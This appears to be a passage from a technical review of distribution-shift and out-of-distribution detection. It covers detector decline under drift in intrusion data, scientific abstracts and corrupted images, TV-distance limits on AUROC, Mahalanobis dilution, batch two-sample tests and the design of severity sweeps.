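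The attacks' movement probably matters a great deal, because classifiers trained on labelled attacks failed too. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 99.8 in the training years, 98.6 in 2011–2013 and 38.7 in 2014–2015. It flags connections that resemble the attacks in its training data, rather than unfamiliar ones, so a detector's tendency to flag anything new can't be the whole explanation.

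Much of the decline before 2014 came from binning the data. Dragoi and colleagues had sorted connection duration and the two byte counts into bins to suit BERT, and they gave all the detectors the binned data. They also ran five detectors on the original numbers. With bins, the average score of these five fell from 82.9 in the training years to 58.0 in 2011–2013. Without bins, it fell only from 84.9 to 77.7, and the autoencoder scored 86.8 in 2011–2013, compared with 44.1 with bins. Even without bins, the average collapsed to 47.1 in 2014.

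Average precision, which summarizes how many of the flagged connections are really attacks, could have hidden that collapse. BERT still scored 78.4% on it in 2014–2015. But because attacks made up most of the traffic, even the one-class SVM, whose AUROC was at chance, reached 87.3%.

### What retraining recovered

Dragoi and colleagues tried three ways of using each new year of training data with BERT. The first trains a new model on all the years so far. The second, fine-tuning, continues training the old model on the new year. The third, distillation, trains a new model on the new year and also trains it to match the old model's predictions, so that it keeps some of what the old model learned.

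| Method | Last training year | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 2007 | 89.0 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 28.6 | 49.0 |
| Pooling | 2010 | 89.9 | 86.6 | 81.9 | 21.2 | 34.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 2010 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 20.6 | 30.0 |
| Distillation | 2007 | 83.7 | 95.1 | 94.4 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Distillation | 2010 | 90.3 | 91.5 | 86.0 | 23.1 | 39.7 |

With data up to 2010, distillation beats the other two methods by an average of 3.4 points over the five test years. Dragoi and colleagues emphasize this improvement, but the detector still performs far below chance in 2014.

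Their results also show a larger effect in the opposite direction. Models trained on data up to 2007 did better in every test year from 2012 on than models also trained on data from 2008 to 2010. For pooling, the average over the test years is 71.3 with data up to 2007 and 62.7 with data up to 2010. This may be because traffic from 2008 to 2010 taught the model to accept connections that resemble later attacks.

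None of these models was trained on traffic from after 2010. An operator in 2014 could have retrained them on the new ordinary traffic if someone could separate it from the attacks, and this might have helped much more.

### Human writing from 2010 to 2020

In AnoShift, both the ordinary inputs and the anomalies changed over time. *Hitting a Moving Target* is closer to a case where only the ordinary inputs change. Its detectors have to pick out sentences written by language models from those written by people, and human writing changes over the years.

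It is hard to verify that a human wrote a text after 2022, because a language model may have helped. The researchers therefore imagined that language models had come into wide use just after 2010. They trained DistilBERT, a small language network, on 2,500 abstracts of scientific papers from 2010 and 2,500 machine-written abstracts. Four language models wrote the machine versions by summarizing real abstracts and then writing new ones from the summaries. The tests used individual sentences from abstracts of later years up to 2020, half of them human and half machine-written.

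The classifier wrongly attributed 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 to a machine, and 26.6% of those from 2020. Its scores for human sentences shifted over the decade, while its scores for machine sentences stayed fairly stable. The machine versions followed the subjects of each year's papers, but the same four models wrote them all, which probably kept their style constant.

The AUROC also fell gradually, but it can be a poor guide to the harm from false accusations. False alarms nearly doubled, from 14.1% to 26.6%. If scores follow normal curves of equal width and the classifier catches 90% of machine sentences throughout, that rise would correspond to a fall in AUROC from only about 95 to 91.

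Drift also distorts estimates for whole collections of text. The researchers tested a widely used method that estimates the share of machine-written text from word frequencies. When trained on 2010 data, it estimated that 2.3% of human-written sentences from 2010 were machine-written, and 15.1% of those from 2020.

The adaptive alternative uses positive-unlabelled learning, as S-PUNA did for shifted images. Here the labelled examples are machine-written, because anyone can produce more with a current language model. The unlabelled pool contains human and machine sentences from the test year. The method estimates what share of the pool is machine-written and sets aside that share, taking the most machine-like sentences. It then trains a classifier to separate the labelled machine sentences from the remainder, and repeats both steps with the improved classifier. If it estimates that half of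 1,000 sentences are machine-written, the 500 least machine-like ones serve as the examples of human writing.

This version recognized 90.2% of human sentences in 2010 and 89.8% in 2020, so it avoided almost all of the drift. But it was worse than the ordinary classifier at catching machine-written text. The researchers suggest that a detector may need labelled human writing to do well on both. Another version added human abstracts from 2010 as labelled examples, and the share of human sentences it recognized fell from 91.1% to 85.9% over the decade. The 2010 examples seem to have reintroduced some of the drift.

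The pools in these experiments were also half machine-written. A journal or school would not know that share in advance, and a pool with very little machine text would give the method less to learn from.

More training data may reduce the problem without adaptation. The researchers also estimated how much of the text in 2025 abstracts was machine-written. Their ordinary classifier, trained on 2020 data, found an increase more than three times as large as their adaptive classifier did. Pangram, a commercial detector trained on millions of texts, gave an estimate close to the adaptive classifier's. Nobody knows the true share, so this agreement is only suggestive.

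### New classes among corrupted images

Another adaptive detector, DART, looks for images of new classes when fog, noise or blur affects familiar and new images alike. Lee, Yang and colleagues (*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, 2026) designed it for settings such as driving, where a change in the weather alters everything the camera sees.

DART keeps two reference points in a network's features, $p_I$ for familiar images and $p_O$ for new ones. It starts by dividing the first batch of images into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group by their MSP, and takes the average features of each group as the two points. For a later image with features $z$, the score is

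$$S(x)=1-\frac{\lVert z-p_I\rVert}{\lVert z-p_I\rVert+\lVert z-p_O\rVert}$$

A high score means the image is probably familiar. An image 2 away from the familiar point and 6 away from the new one scores $1-2/8=0.75$. DART divides each new batch into two groups by this score, removes outliers and moves each point a fifth of the way towards its group's new average. It does this in several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise affect different layers. At regular intervals it also compares the two points with groups based on MSP and swaps the points if they appear to be reversed.

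The main tests used ImageNet pictures as the familiar images and five other collections as the new ones. The table compares unmodified images with images at severity 5, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C. The model is RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network.

| Detector | Unmodified images | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| Energy | 85.5 | 76.2 |
| ODIN | 81.9 | 80.0 |
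| Mahalanobis | 80.6 | 26.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9 | 37.8 |
| ViM | 87.6 | 30.3 |
| DART | 96.1 | 89.1 |

The three detectors that fall below 50 all compare an image with stored information about unmodified training images. Lee and colleagues argue that this information no longer fits once the images change. But the same three detectors stayed between 59 and 66 under corruption on the smaller CIFAR-100 photographs, with a different network. In that test, an adaptive detector called OODD scored 83.6 and DART scored 77.7.

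CLIP, a newer kind of network, also helps. MCM is the counterpart of MSP for CLIP, and its score fell from 96.4 on unmodified images to 81.4 on corrupted ones, while DART's fell from 99.7 to 96.3.

Lee and colleagues break down results by severity only for DART. When familiar and new images had the same severity, its AUROC was 100 at severity 1, 99.6 at severity 3 and 90.4 at severity 5. When the familiar images had severity 5, the AUROC dropped to 0.29 for new images at severity 1 and 0.36 for those at severity 3.

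An AUROC that close to zero means that DART separated the two groups almost perfectly but swapped their labels. Lee and colleagues suspect that the badly corrupted familiar images got lower confidence than the mildly corrupted new ones. That would reverse both DART's first division and the later comparison with MSP that is supposed to correct it. They consider such a mismatch in corruption unlikely when all the images come from the same surroundings. It may not be so rare in fog, where a distant familiar car is harder to see than an unfamiliar animal close to the camera.

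DART also needs enough new images in each batch. In the main tests, half the images in every batch were new. In a separate test with a ResNet-50, reducing their share to 10% lowered the AUROC from 96.5 to 70.3. Starting with five balanced batches and then moving the reference points more slowly raised the AUROC to 96.2 at that share, and gave 89.2 when only 1% of images were new. But an operator who doesn't yet know which images are new would struggle to supply balanced batches.

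### Flagging drift and tolerating it

The harm that sensitivity to drift does to anomaly detection depends on how the drift changes the scores. Suppose that familiar images have an average score of 0 and images from new classes an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC for new classes is then 92. If fog raises every score by exactly 5, the AUROC stays at 92 because the images keep the same ranking, but a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass in clear weather now flags nearly all of them. If the fog's effect instead varies between images with a standard deviation of 3, the AUROC also falls, to 67.

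Two studies of ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison on real images. Mondal and colleagues measured how well detectors separated corrupted ImageNet pictures from ordinary ones, while Lee and colleagues measured how well the same kinds of detector found new classes when all the images were corrupted at severity 5.

| Detector | Detecting the corruption | Detecting new classes under corruption |
|---|---|---|
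| Nearest neighbour | 85.0 | 58.8 |
| ViM | 84.9 | 21.0 |
| Energy | 82.5 | 60.8 |
| ReAct | 82.3 | 65.3 |
| MSP | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.1 | 22.2 |

ViM fits the expected conflict best, since it is nearly the best at detecting corruption and the worst at finding new classes among corrupted images. Mahalanobis doesn't fit, because it is poor at both. Sensitivity to corruption also can't fully explain AUROC values near 20. If corruption affected familiar and new images equally, it would only lower the AUROC towards 50. These detectors must therefore score corrupted familiar images as more unusual than corrupted new ones, which Lee and colleagues don't explain.

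A detector that adapts to drift can fail to warn of it. DART's reference points move with the images, so fog that thickens slowly may not trigger an alarm even as the classifier gets worse. An operator who wants warnings of both anomalies and drift needs a second detector whose reference stays fixed. For the text classifier trained on 2010 abstracts, the second detector could show that scientific writing has changed and that the classifier needs new examples, without labelling any particular abstract as machine-written.

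## Why detectors that catch distant outliers miss small shifts

Most detectors in the sweeps of faces, reviews and X-rays scored close to 50 on the smallest shifts, including some that passed 90 on the largest. One possible reason is that ordinary and shifted inputs overlap so much that no detector could separate them one at a time. Many unchanged features may also mask a real difference, or the features may move in a direction that doesn't raise the detector's outlier score. The network may also not have kept any information about the attribute that shifted.

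### Overlap between ordinary and shifted inputs

The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|$$

The total variation (TV) distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If 30% of brightened X-rays but only 20% of ordinary ones have an average pixel value above some level, the TV distance between the two groups is at least 0.1.

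Any threshold on any score picks out a set of inputs to flag. The share of shifted inputs that a detector catches can therefore exceed its false-alarm rate by no more than TV, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) explains for detectors of machine-written text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the same limit to bound the AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of $u$, the catch rate is at most $u+\mathrm{TV}$, and it can't pass 1. The area under this highest possible curve, with AUROC as a fraction, is

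$$\text{AUROC}\le\int_0^{1-\mathrm{TV}}(u+\mathrm{TV})\,du+\mathrm{TV}=\frac12+\mathrm{TV}-\frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation distance between ordinary and shifted inputs is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can't exceed 59.5%, and a detector that flags 5% of ordinary inputs can't catch more than 15% of shifted ones. A larger network can't raise these limits, because they depend on how much the two input distributions overlap.

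The best possible detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an input is under the shifted distribution than under the ordinary one. Chakraborty and colleagues write that this detector always reaches the AUROC ceiling. But it generally reaches the limit on the catch rate at only one threshold. For two normal curves of equal width with a total variation distance of 0.1, the best AUROC is 57.1.

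The formula also works in reverse, since an observed AUROC implies a minimum TV:

$$\mathrm{TV}\ge 1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\text{AUROC})}$$

On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ImageNet photographs, nearly all post-hoc detectors had an AUROC below 60%, but DisCoPatch reached 90.6%. If that figure is right, the total variation distance (TV) between the ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 image files is at least 0.57, so overlap between the files can't explain the other detectors' low scores. The features those detectors use may still overlap, because processing an image can reduce the TV but not increase it.

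Overlap is a better explanation for faces labelled 25 and 26, whose true ages probably overlap heavily, than for slightly brightened X-rays. A hand X-ray made 20% brighter may be no brighter than many ordinary ones, but the editing can leave traces. Multiplying every pixel by 1.2 and rounding leaves about 40 of the 256 grey levels empty. A detector that counted empty levels could probably spot the edit, unless later processing filled them in. The low scores at small brightness factors may therefore be due more to the detectors than to the images.

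### Dilution among many features

The likelihood ratio requires knowing what the shifted inputs look like. An operator who doesn't know how the data will drift may instead measure distance in every direction at once, as the Mahalanobis detector does.

The 128-feature example for faces showed the cost for one small shift, and a more general illustrative calculation shows how it changes with the size of the shift. Suppose a network has $D$ features that follow independent normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (Statisticians call such features "whitened".) A shift moves one feature up by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone. The squared distance from the centre then has these averages and variances:

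| Inputs | Average squared distance | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $D$ | $2D$ |
| Shifted | $D+\delta^2$ | $2D+4\delta^2$ |

If $D$ is large, both squared distances roughly follow normal curves, so

$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4D+4\delta^2}}\right)$$

Somebody who knew which feature would move, and in which direction, could use that feature alone and get $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$. With 512 features, the two approaches give these AUROCs in per cent:

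| Shift $\delta$ (standard deviations) | Squared distance | Known direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9 | 76.0 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 92.1 |
| 5 | 70.5 | almost 100 |
| 10 | 97.8 | almost 100 |

The same detector can catch distant outliers and miss nearby ones because a shift's contribution to the total grows with the square of its size. A shift of 2 standard deviations adds 4 to a total that already varies by about 32 from one ordinary input to the next, while a shift of 10 adds 100. Adding features gradually makes small shifts harder to detect. To reach an AUROC of 75, a shift must be about 4.0 standard deviations with 128 features and 5.6 with 512.

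Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) ran a similar simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They moved one of 1,024 features by eight standard deviations. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 83.1, and the formula gives 83.4.

They found signs of the same problem in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Photographs from CIFAR-10 stood out in the 120 directions in which the training features varied most. In the other directions the photographs looked like the training data, and those directions added enough to the total score to hold the AUROC down to 75.0.

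Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data, $M_0$, from the distance to each class, $M_k$:

$$\text{RMD}(x)=\min_k\,\big(M_k(x)-M_0(x)\big)$$

In directions that don't distinguish the classes, the two distances are nearly equal, so they cancel. This cancellation raised the AUROC to 100 in the simulation and to 81.1 on CIFAR-10.

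The relative distance is better suited to detecting new classes than attribute shifts. If a change in brightness moves the features in a direction unrelated to the classes, both distances increase by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other cancels the increase. The relative distance should work better for faces that move between the two gender clusters, because they move along the direction that separates the classes. Ren and colleagues didn't test either kind of attribute shift.

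### Where the calculation fails

Real features often violate the assumptions behind the Mahalanobis formula. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two large image networks that classified 87.1% and 84.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The more accurate network gave a much worse Mahalanobis detector. At a threshold that let 95% of ordinary images pass, that detector missed 58.2% of images from new classes, compared with 31.3% for the other.

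The lengths of the more accurate network's feature vectors varied far more than normal distributions would predict. The detector tended to score images with short vectors as ordinary, whether or not they were. If the overall size of the deviations from the centre also varied by 10% from image to image in the 512-feature example, the standard deviation of the squared distance would rise from 32 to about 107. The AUROC for a shift of 10 would then fall from 97.8 to about 74.

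Müller and Hein scaled every feature vector to length 1 before computing distances. This generally improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks and required no examples of outliers.

The number of features can also be a poor guide to the amount of dilution. When Ren and colleagues used a pretrained vision transformer without further training, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector scored 67.2 on the CIFAR-100 task and the relative version scored 79.9. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the scores rose to 94.4 and 93.1. They suggest that fine-tuning removed most of the irrelevant features. It might also remove the features needed to detect an attribute shift.

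The useful features do not always lie in the directions of greatest variation, either. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only some of the directions. A few networks needed only a small number of high-variance directions, while others needed most of them. One vision transformer worked best with mainly the low-variance directions. Always discarding these would therefore make some detectors worse.

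### The direction in which features move

Confidence-based detectors avoid some dilution because they depend only on the features that affect the class scores. They fail when a shift moves inputs towards greater confidence. Park and colleagues sort attribute shifts into three categories, according to where the shifted inputs lie in the network's features:

| Category | Decision boundary | Training data | Confidence-based detectors | Distance-based detectors | Example |
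|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near | Near | Work | Fail | Younger faces |
| 2 | Far | Far | Fail | Work | Later book reviews |
| 3 | Near | Far | Work | Work | Brighter X-rays |

The categories fit these examples well, but Park and colleagues derived them from the same three sweeps. They fit other cases less well, such as research papers from later years, where confidence-based detectors worked but Mahalanobis scored below 50. None of the categories covers shifted inputs that lie closer to the training data than ordinary inputs do.

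Electrical recordings of the brain show a stronger version of this. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested the Mahalanobis detector on recordings distorted in several ways. The detector did better than confidence-based methods when the recording channels were shuffled, for example. But it scored below chance, which is an AUROC of 50, on recordings put through a 4 hertz high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. Its two reported AUROCs there were 32.1 and 25.2.

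This may be because filtering leaves a weaker signal, which produces smaller features nearer the centre. Müller and Hein give a similar explanation for why Mahalanobis detectors often accept plain black or single-coloured images. However, the Mahalanobis detector in the X-ray sweep flagged black rectangles almost perfectly, so this isn't a general rule.

Park and colleagues leave out inputs that are far from the boundary and overlap with the training data, reasoning that such inputs haven't shifted. This confuses inputs with their features, because a photograph can change while the network's features stay the same. Neither family of detectors will then detect the change. The smallest shifts in all three sweeps seem to fall into this omitted category. MSP barely detects a slightly brightened X-ray and Mahalanobis detects it only weakly, but both detect a very bright one, so a shift in a single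 attribute can change category as it grows more severe.

The category also depends on the network. Faces of one-year-olds are close to the training data after ordinary training but far from it after the modified training. An operator therefore can't look up the category of "age" or "brightness" before choosing a detector. The scheme is more useful for explaining a result afterwards and for justifying the use of both kinds of detector.

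### Features that don't register the attribute

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a simple example of a detector failing to detect a new class. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The training task didn't require distinguishing dogs from cats, so the model's features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7, close to the 50 expected by chance.

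A low score can occur because the features contain little information about the shift or because the detector dilutes that information. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ordinary and unusual images. If the classifier can't tell the images apart, the features probably contain little useful information. If it can but Mahalanobis distance can't, the features contain the information but the distance uses it poorly.

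They applied this check to four ImageNet networks. They also recomputed the Mahalanobis distance using only as many principal components as worked best for each set of outliers, which raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the two vision transformers, this nearly closed the gap with the linear classifier, which suggests dilution. But the components that worked best for one set of outliers worsened detection of other sets, so nobody could have chosen them without knowing the outliers in advance.

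A nonlinear classifier might reduce the linear classifier's remaining errors, and so might using an earlier layer, as in the face sweep. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling these errors irreducible.

Even the last layer of the gender classifier in that sweep retained some information about age. MSP, which uses only that layer's features, scored 80.7 on one-year-olds. By the TV formula, the TV distance between the features of infants and adults must be at least 0.38. The Mahalanobis score of 51.2 therefore comes at least partly from dilution and direction. With 128 features, a shift of one standard deviation in a single direction would give a Mahalanobis score of about 51.8, so a score this low doesn't rule out a useful signal in a direction that nobody checked. Training a linear classifier on the features of infants and adults would help settle this, but Park and colleagues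 don't report such a test.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that these failures share a deeper cause. An operator wants to know whether an input came from a different distribution, but a distance-based detector measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a confidence-based detector measures whether the classifier assigns its label a low probability. Inputs from a different distribution often have these properties, but they can also lack them, and inputs from the training distribution can have them.

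ImageNet photographs that show several objects have more than one correct label, and classifiers are less sure about them even though they come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ordinary data, confidence-based scores separated them poorly from new classes, with an AUROC of about 60. Confidence can also be high for a new class, as when a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks.

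The same problem appeared in text. A language model trained to judge how two sentences are related was 96.3% accurate on its usual data. At a threshold that accepted 95% of sentence pairs from that data, MSP also accepted 95.6% of pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance.

A detector that models the training data directly still lacks half of the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that $x$ is shifted depend on

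$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{shifted})}{p(x\mid\text{ordinary})}$$

and training data give only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary values centred on 0 and shifted values centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A correct model of the ordinary data gives an AUROC of 85.5. A model wrongly centred far below zero gives 92.1, because it treats every higher value as more unusual. But if the shift went to −2 instead, the correct model would still score 85.5 and the wrong one would score 7.9. The correct model is therefore a reasonable choice for somebody who doesn't know the direction.

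#### What outlier exposure costs

One response is outlier exposure, which trains the network to classify ordinary images as usual and to give every class the same probability on outliers. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way and compared it with one trained normally, averaging the results over three random seeds.

Outlier exposure improved the detection of most sets of new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on images that had shifted but kept their classes, such as corrupted photographs. This drop matters for attribute shifts because the network makes less confident predictions on inputs it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

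The experiment used one small network and one set of outliers, and it didn't measure whether outlier exposure helped *detect* shifts that preserve the label. An operator could also avoid the loss of accuracy by training a separate network as the detector and leaving the classifier unchanged, but Li and colleagues' objection that the outliers must resemble later inputs would still apply.

They add that the better a classifier's predictions withstand changes in lighting or image quality, the less those predictions can reveal about the changes.

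#### How far the argument goes

Detectors have improved without using any outliers, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that there is "no simple fix". Scaling feature vectors to length 1 improved Mahalanobis detectors across many networks. Park and colleagues' modified training raised the AUROC for one-year-old faces by 39 points without using any children's faces. The score still measured only whether features were unusual, but unusual features had become a better sign of a shift.

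Some apparent failures also come from flaws in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a benchmark that had put one of the network's training classes among the supposed outliers. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6 to 91.1. The paper presents this as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since both find a gap between detectors with and without exposure to outliers.

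It is easier to build a detector for a change in a known attribute than for an unknown class. A hospital worried about brightness can brighten its own X-rays and train a detector on them. The brightened X-rays provide the missing half of the likelihood ratio, which is how likely an image is under the shifted data. Li and colleagues accept that training on example outliers helps when they resemble the outliers the detector later encounters, but doubt that anyone can collect suitable examples of everything unexpected that a self-driving car might encounter.

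Their argument therefore holds best for a detector meant to catch any change. Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, Li and colleagues attribute a loss of more than five AUROC points to ordinary and new-class images whose features can't be told apart. But their evidence is mostly about new classes, and it doesn't show how much of the loss in an attribute sweep is avoidable.

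### What a batch of inputs adds

A shift too small to detect from one input can be detectable from a batch. Suppose a shift raises a detector's average score by 0.1 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 52.8 for single inputs. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt n$, so the difference between ordinary and shifted batches grows to $0.1\sqrt n$ standard deviations of the batch average.

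| Inputs per batch | Difference in standard deviations | AUROC for telling batches apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52.8 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 63.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 2 | 92.1 |
| 900 | 3 | 98.3 |

The TV ceiling rises too, because it now applies to whole batches. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the TV between batches of independent inputs approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow, if the two distributions differ at all. The number of inputs needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is measured between single inputs, so halving this TV requires about four times as many inputs.

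Testing batches also helps when a score moves the wrong way. MSP's AUROC of 38.2 on book reviews from 2013 corresponds to an average shift of about 0.42 standard deviations towards *ordinary*. When scores are averaged over 100 independent reviews, the same shift equals 4.2 standard deviations of that average. A test that reacts to a change in either direction and has a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 99% of such batches, whereas a similar rule caught only about 7% of single reviews.

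Scores within a batch may not be independent, because scans from one machine on one morning may all share a small quirk. If the scores within each batch have a correlation of 0.01, the AUROC for batches of 400 falls from 92.1 to about 74, and no batch size can raise it above 76.

#### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs plausibly came from the same distribution. The simplest version compares the average detector score in a reference set with the average in a new batch. To see how large a difference chance could produce, one can mix the two sets, split the mixture at random into two new sets many times, and recompute the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test reports a shift.

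Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan list several other approaches in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Some tests reduce each input to a few numbers before comparing the sets. Others compare the classifier's outputs. Others use a kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs, to check whether inputs resemble members of their own set more than members of the other.

A classifier two-sample test trains a new network to distinguish the reference set from the batch, then measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. If the distributions are the same and the sets are equal in size, accuracy should be about 50%, and with 200 held-back examples, anything above about 56% would be unusual. Because the network trains on the shifted batch, it can learn the direction of the shift, which avoids much of the dilution that affects a fixed distance. However, it needs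 enough new inputs to learn from.

Ginsberg and colleagues designed their own test, the Detectron, for batches of only 10 to 50 unlabelled inputs. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on the new batch. If the original gives an input class $y$ out of $N$ classes, and a new classifier gives class $i$ the probability $\hat y_i$, the loss for that input is

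$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne y}\log\hat y_i$$

This loss falls as the new classifier moves probability from $y$ to the other classes. Because the classifier must agree on the training data, it has little room to disagree on ordinary inputs but more on shifted ones. The researchers first measure how much disagreement arises on unseen ordinary data, and the test reports a shift if the new batch produces more.

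"A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift" evaluates the Detectron on a newer set of CIFAR-10 photographs, tissue images and heart patients' records, and reports that it outperformed earlier tests at these small sample sizes. The Detectron should respond most to shifts that leave the correct label uncertain, and might ignore a change in brightness that doesn't affect the classification. That makes it better suited to warning of possible mistakes than to checking whether a machine needs adjustment.

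No batch size helps if the detector's scores have exactly the same distribution before and after the shift. A very large batch, on the other hand, can reveal differences too small to affect any decision. Batches are also much less effective when only some inputs have shifted. If the scores of a tenth of the inputs in each batch move by 0.1 standard deviations, the batch average moves by only 0.01, and a batch needs about 40,000 inputs to reach an AUROC of 92, instead of the 400 it would need if every input had shifted.

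## How to design and read a severity sweep

Several of the sweeps so far produced curves with more than one possible explanation because a control was missing or a test group was small. Planning can prevent much of this, since researchers make most of the important choices before they score any shifted inputs.

### Setting up the sweep

A severity sweep starts with choosing an attribute and a unit for the horizontal axis. For an attribute changed by multiplication, such as brightness, a logarithmic scale is fairer than the raw factor because it puts halving and doubling at equal distances from the training value. It also helps to report how much the attribute varies among ordinary inputs. For example, if the average brightness of ordinary X-rays has a standard deviation of 15%, a detector that measured average brightness perfectly would catch only about 40% of images brightened by 20%, at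 a 5% false-alarm rate.

The mix of classes should be the same at every severity. Suppose a detector tends to score boys' X-rays as more unusual than girls', and its AUROC for separating the two is 70. If half the ordinary images are of boys but 80% of the "shifted" ones are, the AUROC between ordinary and shifted images will be 56 even if nothing else has changed. Park and colleagues balanced the classes in their shifted X-rays and reviews, but they don't mention balancing them for the faces or the reviews from 2005.

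The source should stay the same too, including the equipment and the file processing. If this is impossible, as with the brain scans from two studies, researchers can add a control group from the second source with the same attribute value as the training data. The AUROC for this group measures the effect of the change of source alone. Editing the same images in software avoids both problems, but only for attributes that software can change convincingly.

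A sweep also needs a measured zero point. Park and colleagues leave the row for the training value blank. Dua and colleagues report exactly 50.0 there, because they compare their 1,400 unmodified test images with themselves, which gives 50 for any detector. A better method is to split the held-back ordinary inputs in two and use one half as the reference group and the other as severity zero. If the second half scored 58, something would be wrong. For example, the reference group might include training images. Networks tend to be more confident on those, so any new image would look unusual by comparison.

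Most severities in a sweep should be small. Dua and colleagues tested 19 shifted brightness levels. Nine had factors of 2.5 or more, where the Mahalanobis detector already scored above 90. Only two (0.8 and 1.2) were within 20% of the training value. Factors such as 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1 would have shown more about where detection begins. A short pilot on separate inputs can show where the score starts to move away from 50 and where it flattens near 100. The sweep should run in both directions from the training value, because a detector may respond to shifts in only one direction.

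Researchers should fix the detector's settings before scoring any shifted inputs, and report those settings. Two studies' scores for ODIN differ by 25 points on equally bright X-rays, and a single unreported setting seems to explain the gap. If a method needs examples of shifted data for tuning, researchers can use shifts in a different attribute, such as contrast, and keep brightness for the test.

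The last step is to measure the classifier's accuracy on the same inputs at every severity and plot it beside the detection curve, a comparison that Park and colleagues' sweeps lack. The plot should also include a simple detector, such as one based on average pixel value for X-rays or word count for reviews. If word count alone identified the 2014 reviews as well as the Mahalanobis detector did, the network's features would add little.

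### How large the sampling error is

The AUROC can also be computed as an average, which makes its error easier to understand. It is the percentage of ordinary inputs that score lower than a shifted input, averaged over all shifted inputs. If nothing has shifted, these percentages spread evenly between 0 and 100, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The average over 200 shifted inputs then has a standard error of $28.9/\sqrt{200}$, or 2.0 points. The 200 ordinary inputs are also a random sample and add a similar error, which brings the total to about 2.9 points.

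The exact formula for $m$ ordinary and $n$ shifted inputs follows from the variance of the Mann–Whitney test, which *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) gives:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}=\sqrt{\frac{401}{480{,}000}}\approx 0.029$$

An AUROC of 53 is therefore about one standard error above chance. Without any shift, the AUROC would be at least that far from 50 about 30% of the time, so 53 is not evidence of detection.

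| Inputs on each side | Standard error (points) | Range for 95% of unshifted groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 | 38.6–61.4 |
| 200 | 2.9 | 44.3–55.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 47.5–52.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 48.9–51.1 |

The number of pairs can make the test look more precise than it is. With 200 inputs on each side, there are 40,000 pairs to compare, but they aren't independent. Each input belongs to 200 pairs, so one odd photograph affects 200 comparisons. A standard error calculated as if the pairs were independent would be only 0.25 points, which is too small.

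A study needs about 1,450 inputs on each side to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true AUROC of 53 from 50 at the usual 5% significance level. *powerROC* (2025) describes a web tool for such calculations. Testing many severities also makes false positives more likely. With 15 independent unshifted groups, there is a 54% chance that at least one will fall outside the 95% range. In practice the groups usually share one set of ordinary inputs, and an unlucky draw of that set can raise or lower the whole curve. Comparing the other points with the measured zero point helps, because it moves with them.

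A large test, by contrast, can give a statistically clear result for a detector that misses most shifted inputs. With 5,000 inputs on each side, an AUROC of 54 is about seven standard errors above chance. But if the detector's scores follow normal distributions of equal width, it catches only 6.6% of shifted inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gabetni and colleagues reasonably describe AUROCs of 54 to 59 on small ImageNet shifts as close to random detection.

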